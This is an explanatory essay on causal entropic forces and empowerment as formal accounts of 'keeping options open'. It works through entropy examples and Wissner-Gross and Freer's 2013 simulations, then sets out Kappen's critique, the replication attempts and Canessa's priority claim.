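# Causal Entropic Forces and Empowerment: Intelligence as Keeping Options Open

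## What does it mean to keep options open?

Keeping options open means preferring states from which many different futures remain possible, without yet settling on one. Researchers in cybernetics, robotics, physics and machine learning have tried to express this preference as a quantity an agent could maximize, and some think it accounts for much of what looks like intelligence. In *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, Chen and Prokopenko (2024) class several such quantities as intrinsic utilities, meaning benefits that a system gains from its own organization, regardless of external rewards. The best-known physical proposal is the causal entropic force, which pushes a system toward states with a greater diversity of future paths (Wissner-Gross and Freer, *Causal Entropic Forces*, 2013).

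Wissner-Gross and Freer's simplest case is a particle in a two-dimensional box, moved about by random knocks from its surroundings. Close to a wall, many routes are blocked. The middle of the box is farthest from the walls, so it leaves the widest range of random routes open. The researchers reported that their force drove the particle to the center. Diffusion alone would not do this, because the particle's most likely position would stay where it started, even though its average position would drift toward the middle.

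A chess player can show a similar preference. A player who does not yet know where the attack will come from may make another useful move and castle later, so that the king can still go to either side of the board. But the player keeps options open in order to win, whereas the particle has no aim, and its apparent preference comes entirely from the count of its possible futures.

In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, and without working out how their lives would go with and without one. The paper's explanation is that being prepared is a rough stand-in for doing well later, and that counting an agent's options is a way to measure how prepared it is.

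### Measuring a choice in bits

A *state* is a description of a system at one moment, in as much detail as the model requires. The particle's state is its position and momentum. A *path* is a sequence of states, or of actions and states, over a stretch of time, and the *horizon* is how far ahead the paths extend. A *probability distribution* over paths assigns each path a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1.

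Simply counting paths would treat a near-certain future and a freakish one alike. Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, weights them by probability:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the uncertain thing, p(x) is the probability that it turns out to be x, and the sum runs over every possibility. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A choice among 2 equally likely doors has an entropy of 1 bit, among 4 doors 2 bits, and among 8 doors 3 bits. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. If someone chooses among four doors with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits instead of 2. The entropies of successive choices add. If 2 doors each lead to 4 more, there are 8 paths, and when all are equally likely their entropy is 1 + 2 = 3 bits. *Path entropy* is the entropy of a distribution over future paths.

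Entropy does not distinguish a future that an agent controls from one that merely happens to it. For that one needs two more quantities, whose standard formulas appear in Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*. *Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. *Mutual information* is the reduction:

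I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a room has four buttons and four doors, and a visitor presses a button at random. With reliable wiring, each button opens its own door. With loose wiring, buttons 1 and 2 each open door 1 or door 2 at random, and buttons 3 and 4 do the same with doors 3 and 4. With dead wiring, a random door opens no matter which button the visitor presses.

| Wiring | Entropy of the door | Entropy of the door, given the button | Mutual information |
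|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Loose | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Dead | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An observer who saw only the doors could not tell the three rooms apart. Much of the disagreement over how to formalize "options" is about which column matters.

### An agent on a small grid

Most of the later theories put the agent in a *Markov decision process*, a model in which an agent picks actions and the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. For example, the agent might move around a three-by-three board, where the state is the square it stands on. At each step it can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right, unless a wall blocks it. The model may include chance. On a slippery floor, a move to the right might succeed only four times in five. Most applications also include a reward, a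 number that scores each step, but several theories in this field do without one.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Take every available move with equal probability" is a policy, and so is "head for the center and stay there".

Now make the bottom-right square a pit with no way out. It is then an *absorbing state*, one that the agent can never leave, which is how such models usually represent death or permanent shutdown. On a dry floor, the number of different two-step paths from each starting square is:

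| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| **Middle** | 15 | 21 | 13 |
| **Bottom** | 11 | 13 | 1 (pit) |

The center scores highest, much as it does for the particle in its box. The pit has only one path, "remain in the pit", so its entropy is zero. With a horizon of two steps, each square beside the pit has 13 paths and the top-left corner has 11, because the corner allows fewer moves and only one of the four moves from a square beside the pit leads into it. With a horizon of six steps on the same board, the order reverses, with 2,187 paths from the corner and 2,155 from either square beside the pit. Paths that enter the pit stop branching, and the resulting loss compounds as the horizon grows.

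A horizon cuts the future off sharply. The alternative is a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts. Suppose something is worth 2 units at every step, starting now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ..., or 20. With a factor of 0.5, it is 4. An agent that drops into the pit after the first step keeps only its first 2 units, so it loses nine-tenths of the total with a factor of 0.9 and half with a factor of 0.5. How strongly an option-counting agent avoids an absorbing state therefore depends a good deal on the choice of discount factor.

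Whether an agent has options also depends on what counts as a path. Suppose the agent in the pit can still choose "left" or "up", but neither has any effect. Many sequences of actions are then possible but only one sequence of states, so a measure of variety based on actions alone would still be high.

### Forces that come from counting

Physical systems drift toward states that can be arranged in more ways, even with no agent involved. *On the Origin of Gravity and the Laws of Newton* (Verlinde, 2010) introduces this idea with the textbook example of a polymer, a long molecule made of many links. Each link can swivel freely, and every shape of the chain has the same energy, so no spring-like bond pulls the ends together. Yet a chain in a warm fluid still pulls back when stretched.

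A chain can be crumpled in many more ways than it can be stretched. A toy chain of ten links, each pointing either left or right, has only one arrangement that stretches it fully to the right. It has 45 arrangements with eight links to the right and two to the left, and 252 with five each way, where the two ends meet. Molecules of the surrounding fluid keep knocking the links into new positions, nearly all of which are more crumpled than a taut chain. Someone holding the ends apart feels this tendency to crumple as a steady pull.

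Physicists write the entropy of such a system as S = k_B log Ω, where Ω is the number of arrangements and k_B, Boltzmann's constant, converts the count into physical units. The force is then

F = T∇S

In words, the force equals the temperature times the slope of the entropy, and it points in the direction in which entropy rises. Roos (2013), in *Entropic forces in Brownian motion*, works the polymer through. For a chain of N links of length l, the probability of finding the free end at one particular point, a distance r from the fixed end, falls off as a bell curve, in proportion to exp(−3r²/2Nl²). That probability is proportional to the number of arrangements, so taking its logarithm gives the entropy, and differentiating with respect to r and multiplying by T gives

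F = −3k_B T r / (N l²)

The minus sign means that the pull is inward. The pull doubles if the stretch doubles, as in Hooke's law for an ordinary spring. It also doubles if the absolute temperature doubles, which shows its statistical origin. A chain with twice as many links pulls half as hard at the same stretch.

Verlinde notes that as a polymer chain contracts and does work on whatever holds it, it draws the energy from the heat of the surrounding fluid. An isolated polymer in a vacuum has no such heat to draw on, and *Is Gravity an Entropic Force?* (2010) points out that it feels no entropic force.

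An ordinary entropic force depends on the arrangements available now. The polymer chain crumples because of the knocks it is receiving, and its future plays no part. The same recipe gives the particle in its box no push, because every spot in the interior offers as many present arrangements as any other, so the entropy has no slope. To get a slope, Wissner-Gross and Freer replace present arrangements with whole future paths starting from each spot. This step is new, and it needs a separate justification because the polymer example doesn't justify it.

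### Ashby's regulator and von Foerster's rule

Cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, had linked variety to survival decades earlier. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) defined *variety* as the number of distinct elements in a set, or the base-2 logarithm of that number. A pack of 52 cards therefore has a variety of 52, or 5.7 bits. He then described a game in which a disturbance picks a row of a table, and a regulator sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator succeeds if that letter is *a*.

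| Disturbance | Reply α | Reply β | Reply γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

In this table the regulator always wins by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Suppose the table instead has nine disturbances but still only three replies, and no letter appears twice in the same column. Each reply can then produce an *a* for at most one disturbance, so three replies can produce it for at most three. The same limit holds for every other letter, so nine disturbances must lead to at least three different outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's replies. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

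In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn treat the law as advice to collect options. They argue that because the possible disturbances are unlimited, a system should try to maximize its internal variety to be ready for anything. Their page also contains a counterexample. A bacterium looking for food and avoiding poison can only increase or decrease its random movement, yet it copes with a fairly complicated world. Surroundings often damp disturbances on their own, and then a few actions are enough. Ashby's regulator also has a different aim from an agent that seeks the greatest variety of outcomes. Both benefit from a large repertoire, but the regulator needs many available actions to hold the outcome still, which is close to the opposite of seeking variety.

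The physicist and cybernetician Heinz von Foerster turned the preference into a rule of conduct. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a Paris lecture to family therapists, von Foerster (1991) advised people to "act so as to increase the number of choices". He tied the rule to responsibility because, in his view, people are free to decide questions that logic does not settle and must answer for what they decide. The *Anthology* of his principles by von Foerster (1995) prints the rule as a command, "Act always", but an editors' note in the online version, crediting Horst Lehrheuer, reports that he later changed the wording to "I always try to act" in a conversation with Bernhard Poerksen. The first-person wording fits his view that ethics concerns only what "I shall" do, while telling others what they shall do is moral code.

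Von Foerster's rule is badly underspecified as a quantity to maximize. It leaves unclear whose choices should increase, the actor's or everybody's, and what makes two choices different. In *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016), Paul Pangaro reads "choices" as viable alternatives that suit the situation, rather than arbitrary ones. That is surely the sensible reading, but it requires judging which alternatives are worth having, which a bare count was supposed to avoid. Salge and colleagues nonetheless list von Foerster among the forerunners of their measure.

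### What a measure might count

Later attempts to make the idea precise all score a state by what could follow from it, but they differ in what they count. Salge and colleagues describe this approach as asking "what would be a good state to be in?" and distinguish it from motives such as curiosity, which depend on what an agent has already learned.

One way to define options is as the paths that could happen. Path entropy counts these paths whether the agent or chance determines which one happens. Over a single step, a room with eight doors, one of which blows open at random, has a path entropy of 3 bits, while a room with two doors that the visitor opens with buttons has at most 1 bit.

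Options can also mean the outcomes the agent could bring about. *Empowerment* measures options in this sense. It is the most information an agent's actions could carry into its later states or observations, measured as a channel capacity. This reverses the earlier result for the two rooms. The windblown room scores zero because nothing the visitor does affects which door opens, and the obedient room scores 1 bit.

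Finally, options can mean the goals an agent could reach. POWER, a measure from Alexander Turner and colleagues, averages an agent's ability to achieve goals over a distribution of them, so it requires an assumption about which goals are likely. For example, eight doors that open reliably might lead to eight storerooms that differ only in the number painted on the wall, while two equally reliable doors lead to a kitchen and to the street. The eight doors offer more paths and more control, but the two are worth more to a visitor who might be hungry or might want to go home.

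## What did the 2013 paper propose and show?

Wissner-Gross and Freer published *Causal Entropic Forces* in Physical Review Letters in April 2013. Wissner-Gross worked at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab, and Freer was a mathematician at the University of Hawaii. They had noticed that entropy maximization was associated with intelligence in several fields. Go programs, for example, had started to beat human players by keeping as many future game states as possible reachable. Nobody had yet connected intelligence and entropy in a physical formula, and they offered theirs as "a first step".

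### From arrangements to paths

An ordinary entropic force pushes a system toward macrostates that contain more microstates. A *microstate* is one exact arrangement of the system, and a *macrostate* is a coarser description that many microstates fit. For the polymer, each shape of the chain is a microstate, and each distance between its ends is a macrostate.

Wissner-Gross and Freer kept this scheme but put different things into it. Their microstate is a whole path lasting a fixed time τ, the horizon. Their macrostate is the set of all paths that begin in the same state, so each macrostate corresponds to exactly one present state. Its entropy, which they call *causal path entropy*, measures how varied the futures from that state are:

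S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Here X is the macrostate, x(0) is the present state, x(t) is a path that starts there, and Pr is the path's probability. The symbol Dx(t) marks a *path integral*, which adds up contributions from every possible path. If time and space came in steps, this would be Shannon's formula applied to a list of paths, with natural logarithms and Boltzmann's constant setting the units. Wissner-Gross and Freer include the surroundings by adding up the chances of each path over everything the environment might do in the meantime.

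The *causal entropic force* follows the same recipe as the polymer's pull:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present macrostate X₀

On the three-by-three board described earlier, if all two-step paths are equally likely, the path entropy is 3.5 bits in the top-left corner, 3.9 bits in the top middle and 4.4 bits in the center. These differences take the place of the slope and would push a corner piece inward.

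Physicists had defined entropies over paths before, but the macrostates could be spread out in time, such as the average of a quantity along the whole path. The slope of that kind of entropy describes a system's large-scale behavior and generally does not give a force on a particular object at a particular moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that their version does, because each of their macrostates is a present state, which a force can act on.

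The formula has two free parameters. The *causal path temperature* T_c sets how strongly the system leans toward states with varied futures, and τ sets how far ahead those futures run. Wissner-Gross and Freer also interpret T_c as the rate at which paths in an imaginary collection turn into one another, much as a polymer in a warm fluid keeps changing shape.

"Causal Entropic Forces" lists three cases in which the force vanishes. If the system's dynamics are the same everywhere, the possible paths have the same shape from every starting point, so their entropy has no gradient. If the horizon shrinks to zero, paths have no time to diverge. If both the system and its environment are deterministic, each state has only one future, so the entropy is zero everywhere. The force therefore needs both obstacles and noise. The simulations provided obstacles by confining everything to a bounded region,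 and noise by adding random knocks.

### The working formula

Wissner-Gross and Freer derived a form of the force that is easier to compute for mechanical systems. They choose which parts of the system to force, such as a cart on a track, and connect only those parts to a heat reservoir at temperature T_r. They divide time into intervals of length ε, which must be short compared with the time over which the system's internal forces change appreciably. Over each interval, friction cancels a forced part's old momentum while a random kick f, drawn from a bell curve, gives it a new one.

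The derivation starts by asking how the path entropy changes when the starting position q_j(0) of a forced part j shifts slightly. With Pr as shorthand for Pr(x(t)|x(0)), the answer is:

F_j = −k_B T_c ∫ [∂Pr/∂q_j(0)] ln Pr Dx(t)

Differentiation also produces a second term, but Wissner-Gross and Freer show that it integrates to zero because paths outside the allowed region have probability zero.

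The probability of each step in a path depends only on the state at the start of that step, so the probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The starting position appears only in the first factor, so taking the derivative with respect to the starting position changes only that factor.

The position after the first step follows a bell curve with variance k_B T_r ε²/4m_j, where m_j is the mass of the part. Shifting the start shifts the whole curve. The slope of a bell curve at any point equals its height there times the distance from the middle, divided by the variance, up to a sign. Here the distance from the middle is f_j(0)ε²/2m_j, the displacement that the first kick causes. The mass and the interval cancel, and the derivative is simply the original probability multiplied by 2f_j(0)/(k_B T_r). Substituting this gives the paper's equation 11:

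F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr ln Pr Dx(t)

The force is an average of the possible first kicks that gives more weight to kicks leading to more varied, and so individually less probable, paths. Suppose a kick to the left and an equal kick to the right are equally likely. A left kick has two equally likely continuations, because there is a wall on that side, and a right kick has eight. Each leftward path then has a probability of 1/4 and each rightward path 1/16. Using base-2 logarithms, the weights −log₂ Pr are 2 and 4. With a right kick as +1 and a left kick as −1, the average of kick times weight is ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, so the force points right. If both kicks had eight continuations, the average would be zero.

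Equation 11 measures the variety of paths open to the whole system, including parts that the force doesn't act on, so the force on a cart can depend on what the pole attached to it might do. The calculation of these paths includes friction, random kicks and the system's internal forces, but not the causal entropic force itself. The force on an object therefore depends on what would happen if that object drifted at random from now on, and it is recalculated from each new state.

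### The particle and the pole

Wissner-Gross and Freer tried the formula on four simulated systems. For the particle in a box, they applied the force in both dimensions, and the particle moved to the center.

Other formulas also make a particle seek the center of a box. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (2026) describes a ball in a box whose walls halve its speed on impact. One agent steered the ball to maximize a different quantity, which falls when small disturbances are damped out, and this kept the ball away from the walls. An agent acting at random spread the ball evenly over the interior. The paper attributes the avoidance of the walls to their damping, and it mentions that researchers have reported center-seeking for empowerment too. A particle that settles in the middle is therefore weak evidence for any one of these theories.

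A harder test used a pole hanging from a cart that can move back and forth. The problem is to swing the pole up and balance it. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force only to the cart, starting with the pole hanging straight down. The cart swung the pole upright and kept it there, with small wobbles that reminded them of how a standing person sways. Earlier research had shown that noise acting in the present can help steady an inverted pendulum. In this simulation, noise that might arrive in the future was enough both to raise the pole and to keep it upright.

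Wissner-Gross and Freer give a heuristic argument for why an upright pole has more possible futures. The cart can move an upright pole to any other angle with little energy, whereas it must first lift a hanging one. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but it would keep turning in one direction, which would limit its range of angular momentum. Because a path includes momentum as well as position, this would reduce the variety of paths open to the pole. The paper does not compare the computed entropies of a hanging, a whirling and a balanced pole.

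### The two puzzles

The other two simulations imitated experiments on animals. In tests of tool use, a chimpanzee or crow must use one object to get at another in a space too narrow for the animal to reach into. Wissner-Gross and Freer represented the animal as a large disk and the tool as a smaller, loose disk. They fixed a second small disk, the object to be reached, inside a tube too narrow for the large disk but wide enough for the tool.

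The force acted on the large disk, which ran into the tool disk and sent it into the tube, where it knocked the disk inside free. The large disk then bumped the freed disk about, in what Wissner-Gross and Freer call "a sort of 'play'". Equation 11 suggests that the force led to the disk's release because the disk could not change position while stuck in the tube, and so could add to the variety of possible paths only once it was free.

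The social puzzle was based on experiments in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants had to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring an object within reach. Each of two separate compartments held a disk and a lightweight handle. A string connected the handles and ran around a horizontal bar that could move up and down. A target disk sat on the bar, where neither of the other disks could reach it at first.

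Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and the drag so that pulling both handles together moved the target down much more strongly than pulling one handle, or pulling both at different times. They also started the two disks at unequal positions, so the disks had to coordinate their timing. If one began pushing too early, the string could slip out of the other's reach. A separate causal entropic force acted on each disk. The disks lined up, pushed both handles down together and brought the target into their compartments, where both could knock it around.

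If the path entropy in this puzzle covers every part of the system, as it does in equation 11, then the forces on the two disks are slopes of the same quantity, and neither disk could gain at the other's expense. In that case, the puzzle tests "cooperation" only in the sense of coordination between two bodies with a common objective. It leaves out the conflicts of interest that make cooperation difficult for animals and people.

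In all four systems, Wissner-Gross and Freer found nontrivial behavior when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. The energy k_B T_c had to exceed the characteristic energy of the system's motion, which for the pole is the energy needed to lift it from hanging. The horizon had to exceed the characteristic time of that motion, such as the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

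Lifting a 1-kilogram weight on a light, 1-meter rod from the bottom to the top takes about 20 joules, so T_c would have to be above 10²⁴ kelvin. The weight takes about 1.2 seconds to swing down from horizontal and up to horizontal on the other side, and the horizon would have to be longer than that. For objects of everyday size, then, T_c sets the strength of the force and has little to do with any temperature a thermometer could measure.

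### What the designs can show

Wissner-Gross and Freer wrote that, to their knowledge, these were the first successful completions of such animal tests by "only a simple physical process". They also wrote that the sophisticated behavior of some of their systems suggested "a potentially general thermodynamic model of adaptive behavior", and that causal entropic forces "might" serve as the basis of such a model.

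"Causal Entropic Forces" also sketched how the force could arise in living things. An agent might learn a model of its world, use it to sample possible futures, and steer toward states that leave more futures open. Such agents would be "competing to consume future histories", as organisms compete for material resources, and keeping many futures open could help them survive change. How much it helped would depend on how strongly the force acted on them and how far ahead they could anticipate.

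That evolutionary story is a conjecture, and the simulations don't test it. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out on his blog that there is no real reason why the particles should feel this force, and that the researchers "just imposed that property". The simulations show at most how these objects would behave if something pushed them toward more varied futures. They don't show whether anything in nature does so.

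The puzzles also do not establish how general the behavior is. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose which parts the force acted on, where the walls were, how heavy the disks were and where everything started. In both puzzles they placed a trapped object in a small world where freeing it greatly increased the variety of possible motion. Their setup therefore made the solution an experimenter would hope for the same as the state of highest path entropy. An animal in such an experiment usually wants food, but the force would free a pebble as readily as a peanut if both moved in the same way.

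The results are still not trivial, because no one programmed the large disk to use a tool, and the solution takes several collisions in the right order. But one successful layout does not show how often the method would succeed on others. The paper gives no success rates and leaves its control experiments to the supplement. Testing the method on puzzles that someone else designed, and counting successes across many masses, drag settings and starting positions, would give more convincing evidence.

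### Sampling the futures

A program cannot follow every possible path, so in practice it estimates the force from a sample. Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017), in *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, spell out one way to do this. They applied the causal entropic force to crowds of simulated agents, which makes their work an independent use of the idea, though not a rerun of the 2013 puzzles. For each agent they generate N hypothetical random paths and compute

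F = (2θ/TN) Σ f_n(0) ln(Ω_n/⟨Ω_n⟩)

In this formula, θ replaces T_c, and T is the temperature of the random paths. The sum runs over the sampled paths, and f_n(0) is the first kick on path n. Ω_n is the path's "volume", defined as 1/(N × Pr), so improbable paths have large volumes. The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote the average over the sample. Paths with above-average volume push the agent in the direction of their first kick, and paths with below-average volume push it the opposite way. This is equation 11 in sampled form. Dividing by the average volume makes no difference over many samples, because random kicks in all directions cancel out.

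In the paper's method, the hypothetical paths contain random noise, which the computed force replaces in the agent's actual motion.

The probability of a whole path is hard to estimate from a sample, so Hornischer and colleagues approximate a path's volume by how far it spreads out, using the average squared distance of its points from their mean position. A path cramped by an obstacle gets a small volume, which sensibly steers agents away from obstacles. But spread is not the same as improbability, since a path that circled tightly on the spot could be both very unlikely and very compact. An agent that follows this estimate is steering toward open space, so its success is weaker evidence about path entropy as Wissner-Gross and Freer defined it.

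Attempts to repeat the simplest of the four simulations have had mixed results. Since 2017, a programmer called dyth has kept a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that generates random walks from the particle's current state and uses them to choose its next step. According to the project's description in November 2024, the program still could not reliably reproduce what Wissner-Gross and Freer had found. The computed arrow pointed the opposite way from the one expected, and dyth blamed an error in the code. The cause may be a reversed weighting, because the program moved the particle toward its most likely destination, while equation 11 gives extra weight to kicks that lead to less likely paths.

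By December 2024 the program instead compressed each whole walk into a few numbers, estimated how densely the walks clustered, and fed the results into an algorithm from the supplement to Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper. The particle still did not move toward the center, and dyth did not know why.

*Notes On Entropic Forcing*, an undated set of personal notes, describes a more successful attempt. Its author repaired a third party's Python program, and the particle went to the center of the box and stayed near it. The program tries several first actions, follows each with a series of random ones, and estimates how crowded the region around each end state is. It then adds up the first actions, weighting each by the negative of its crowding, so that the particle moves away from common outcomes. This quantity is simpler than path entropy because it depends only on where the walks end, not on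 the routes they take.

Neither attempt settles much, because the failure may come from a programming mistake and the success comes from a different formula. But the particle in a box should be the easiest of the four results to reproduce, and whether it appears seems to depend on how the programmer estimates the variety of paths. There may also be a more fundamental problem. Kappen (2013) argues in *Comment* that under the kind of noise in these examples, the path entropy is the same from every starting state, which would make the force zero.

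## Do the equations produce the reported force?

Kappen's objection applies to any system whose next state is the present state plus a predictable change plus random noise. The particle in a box and the cart with its pole both qualify, as long as the state includes momentum. The predictable change can have any complexity, but the noise has to follow a bell curve and be equally strong in every state.

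### A sum of constants

Because the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a whole path is the sum of the entropies of its steps:

S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + ⟨s₁(x₁)⟩ + ⟨s₂(x₂)⟩ + ...

Here s_t(x_t) is the uncertainty about the next state once the system has reached x_t, and the brackets ⟨ ⟩ average over all the states it might have reached at time t. This step is uncontroversial. *Nonequilibrium thermodynamics of the asymmetric Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2022) splits path entropy in the same way for networks of many interacting elements.

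For a bell curve in one dimension, each term is

s = ½ ln(2πν) + ½

where ν is the variance of the noise. The center of the curve does not appear in the formula. Gravity and other predictable forces shift the center, but only the noise sets the width. If ν is the same everywhere, every term is the same from every starting state, and so is the total. The path entropy then has no slope, and the force is zero.

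The variance of the random kicks in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model depends on the mass, the reservoir temperature and the length of the interval, but not on the state. Kappen therefore concluded that their theory cannot explain the behavior they reported.

Equation 11, the paper's working formula, leads to the same result. It averages the first kick f_j(0), weighted by −Pr ln Pr. Every path can be paired with another that has the same later kicks but the opposite first kick. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the two paths are equally probable and have the same weight, so their contributions cancel. The earlier example with two continuations on the left and eight on the right avoided this cancellation only because its wall reduced the number of random outcomes.

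If the noise does vary from place to place, the formula gives a force, though an odd one. Doubling the variance adds half a bit to the entropy of each step, so in a box that was warmer at one end, the force would push a particle toward the warm end even if it had no more room to move there than at the cold end.

### Five sites in a row

A small example shows how much the force depends on the walls. A token on a line of five sites moves left or right with equal probability, and the horizon is two steps.

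Suppose a blocked move leaves the token where it is. From site 1, the possible paths are 1-1-1, 1-1-2, 1-2-1 and 1-2-3. From site 3, they are 3-2-1, 3-2-3, 3-4-3 and 3-4-5. Each path has a probability of 1/4, so the path entropy is 2 bits at both sites. It is also 2 bits at the other three sites, so there is no force anywhere.

If blocked moves are removed, a token at the end of the line has to step inward. From site 1 it must go to site 2, where it has its first choice, so the path entropy is 1 bit. From site 2, the path 2-1-2 has a probability of 1/2, and 2-3-2 and 2-3-4 have 1/4 each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Site 3 still has 2 bits, so the force points toward the center.

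The table adds two more rules. Sites 4 and 5 mirror sites 2 and 1.

| What happens at the ends | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blocked move means staying put | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Blocked moves are removed | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Stepping off the line ends the path | 1.5 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| All paths that stay on the line are equally likely | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |

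The recipe in equation 11 agrees. At site 2, with blocked moves removed, the leftward path has a weight of 1 bit and the two rightward paths have weights of 2 bits each. The average is ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½, a push to the right. If blocked moves mean staying put, all four paths have a weight of 2 bits and the average is zero. The three-by-three board described earlier had a slope because its blocked moves were also removed.

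### Elastic or absorbing walls

Kappen writes that collisions with the walls are elastic in all of the 2013 examples, so particles bounce off without losing energy. He treats each bouncing path as the mirror image of a path that would have gone straight through the wall. Bouncing then changes where paths go but not their number or probability, much as in the "staying put" row of the table. Absorbing walls could make the path entropy depend on the starting point, but he notes that the behavior would then come entirely from the walls.

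The main text by Wissner-Gross and Freer can be read differently. They state that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero, and their drawing shows the force pointing away from an excluded region. Taken literally, this means removing those paths, which can produce a force. But the statement is also true of elastic walls, because a particle that bounces off them never gets outside.

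Their derivation uses the statement to eliminate a leftover term, which works only if the probabilities of all paths from any start add up to 1. Walls that deleted paths would break this condition, because they would delete more paths from a start near the wall than from one in the middle. Rescaling the surviving probabilities would restore it, but then the noise near a wall would no longer have the bell-curve form it has in the middle. So the derivation can work for the box only if the noise differs from what the paper describes.

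Removing paths at the ends of the track would push the cart toward the middle, but it doesn't obviously explain why the pole would rise. Gravity changes where the pole is likely to go next, but by Kappen's formula that has no effect on path entropy.

### Hidden variables and continuous time

Kappen acknowledges that the sum formula fails if an observer can see only some of a system's variables, because the present observation then no longer determines the probabilities of the next one. He allows that this might explain the tool puzzle and the cooperation puzzle, but not the particle or the pole. He adds that Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention hidden variables as a requirement.

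Hidden variables could matter when a particle bounces off a wall. If a particle very close to a wall gets one random kick, it either moves away directly or bounces and lands among the same places. The bounce folds one half of the bell curve of possible positions onto the other, so the entropy of position is almost 1 bit lower than in open space. Exact velocity measurements would recover the missing bit, because a particle that bounced has traveled farther to reach the same place and must be moving faster. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths by both position and momentum, so in principle their definition includes this bit, but imprecise measurements would still lose part of it.

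Shrinking the time steps to zero does not produce a force either. Halving the interval doubles the number of steps and lowers the entropy of each by half a bit, so the total entropy has no finite limit. A force requires only a difference in entropy between starting points, but that difference is zero at every interval.

The usual remedy is *relative entropy*, which measures how far one distribution over paths departs from a reference distribution. Kappen gives it for two systems with the same noise but different predictable motion:

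K(x₀) = ½ ⟨∫ u²/ν dt⟩

In this one-dimensional form, u is the difference between the two predictable motions. K can depend on the starting point, so its slope might supply the reported force. K can also be read as the effort of steering a system with pushes of size u, which connects it to control theory. But the force would depend on the choice of reference motion, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify.

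### What the programs may have measured

Wissner-Gross and Freer appear not to have published a reply to Kappen. Their simulations still showed a force, and a likely explanation is that the program estimated something other than exact path entropy. Many plausible substitutes vary from place to place, which would produce a force.

One such substitute is the entropy of where paths end, regardless of how they get there. Suppose every step doubles a small deviation near an unstable point, such as an upright pole, and halves it near a stable one. Each step also adds noise of variance σ². After two steps, the variance of the final state is 5σ² near the unstable point and 1.25σ² near the stable one, so the end-state entropy is 1 bit higher near the unstable point. The path entropy is the same in both places. A program that used end-state entropy would therefore favor the upright pole, for a reason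 that resembles Wissner-Gross and Freer's informal explanation.

The choice of substitute can also reverse the result. Hornischer's master's thesis (2015), also titled *Causal Entropic Forces*, rederives equation 11 and then, like the later work with Herminghaus and Mazza, uses the spread of each sampled path in place of its improbability. In one series, Hornischer measured the spread of positions and raised the reservoir temperature, which lengthens the sampled paths. The particle went to the center of the box at a temperature of 0.03 in the thesis's units, settled at the middle of a wall at 0.05, and stayed in a corner at 0.07.

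In another version, Hornischer measured the spread of momenta. Bouncing off a wall reverses part of a particle's momentum and so increases this spread, which means the force would have pulled the particle toward the walls. Hornischer therefore inverted the force so that obstacles repelled the particle. This is a reasonable way to build an agent that avoids obstacles, but the definition of path entropy fixes the sign of the force, so these simulations don't confirm the 2013 equations.

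### Canessa's claim to priority

The physicist Enrique Canessa made a different complaint. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, argued that a paper of his from 2004 already contained the main relations, in a simpler model of particles that together form an elastic body. He set the two groups of equations side by side. One of his reads

F = −k_B T Σ (∂p_i/∂x) ln p_i

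which has the same form as the equation from which Wissner-Gross and Freer derived their working formula. He also expressed the slope of each probability as a force multiplied by that probability, as they did.

The resemblance is real, but differentiating Shannon's formula gives an expression of this form whatever the probabilities refer to. In Canessa's model, p_i is the probability that the system is in state i, and the force f_i comes from how that state's energy changes as particles move. His equations contain no time horizon or future paths, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer's f_j(0) is the random force at the start of a path. The comment supports a claim to priority for the algebra, but a much weaker one for the step from present states to future paths.

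*Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) cites both papers for the idea that maximizing path entropy drives an agent away from constraints. It reprints the 2013 formula without mentioning Kappen's objection.

### Thermodynamics or a control rule

Even if someone repaired the formula so that it gave a force in every example, it would still be unclear what kind of force it was. Wissner-Gross and Freer write that it can be "treated as a real microscopic force", but a slope can be well defined even when no physical force acts along it.

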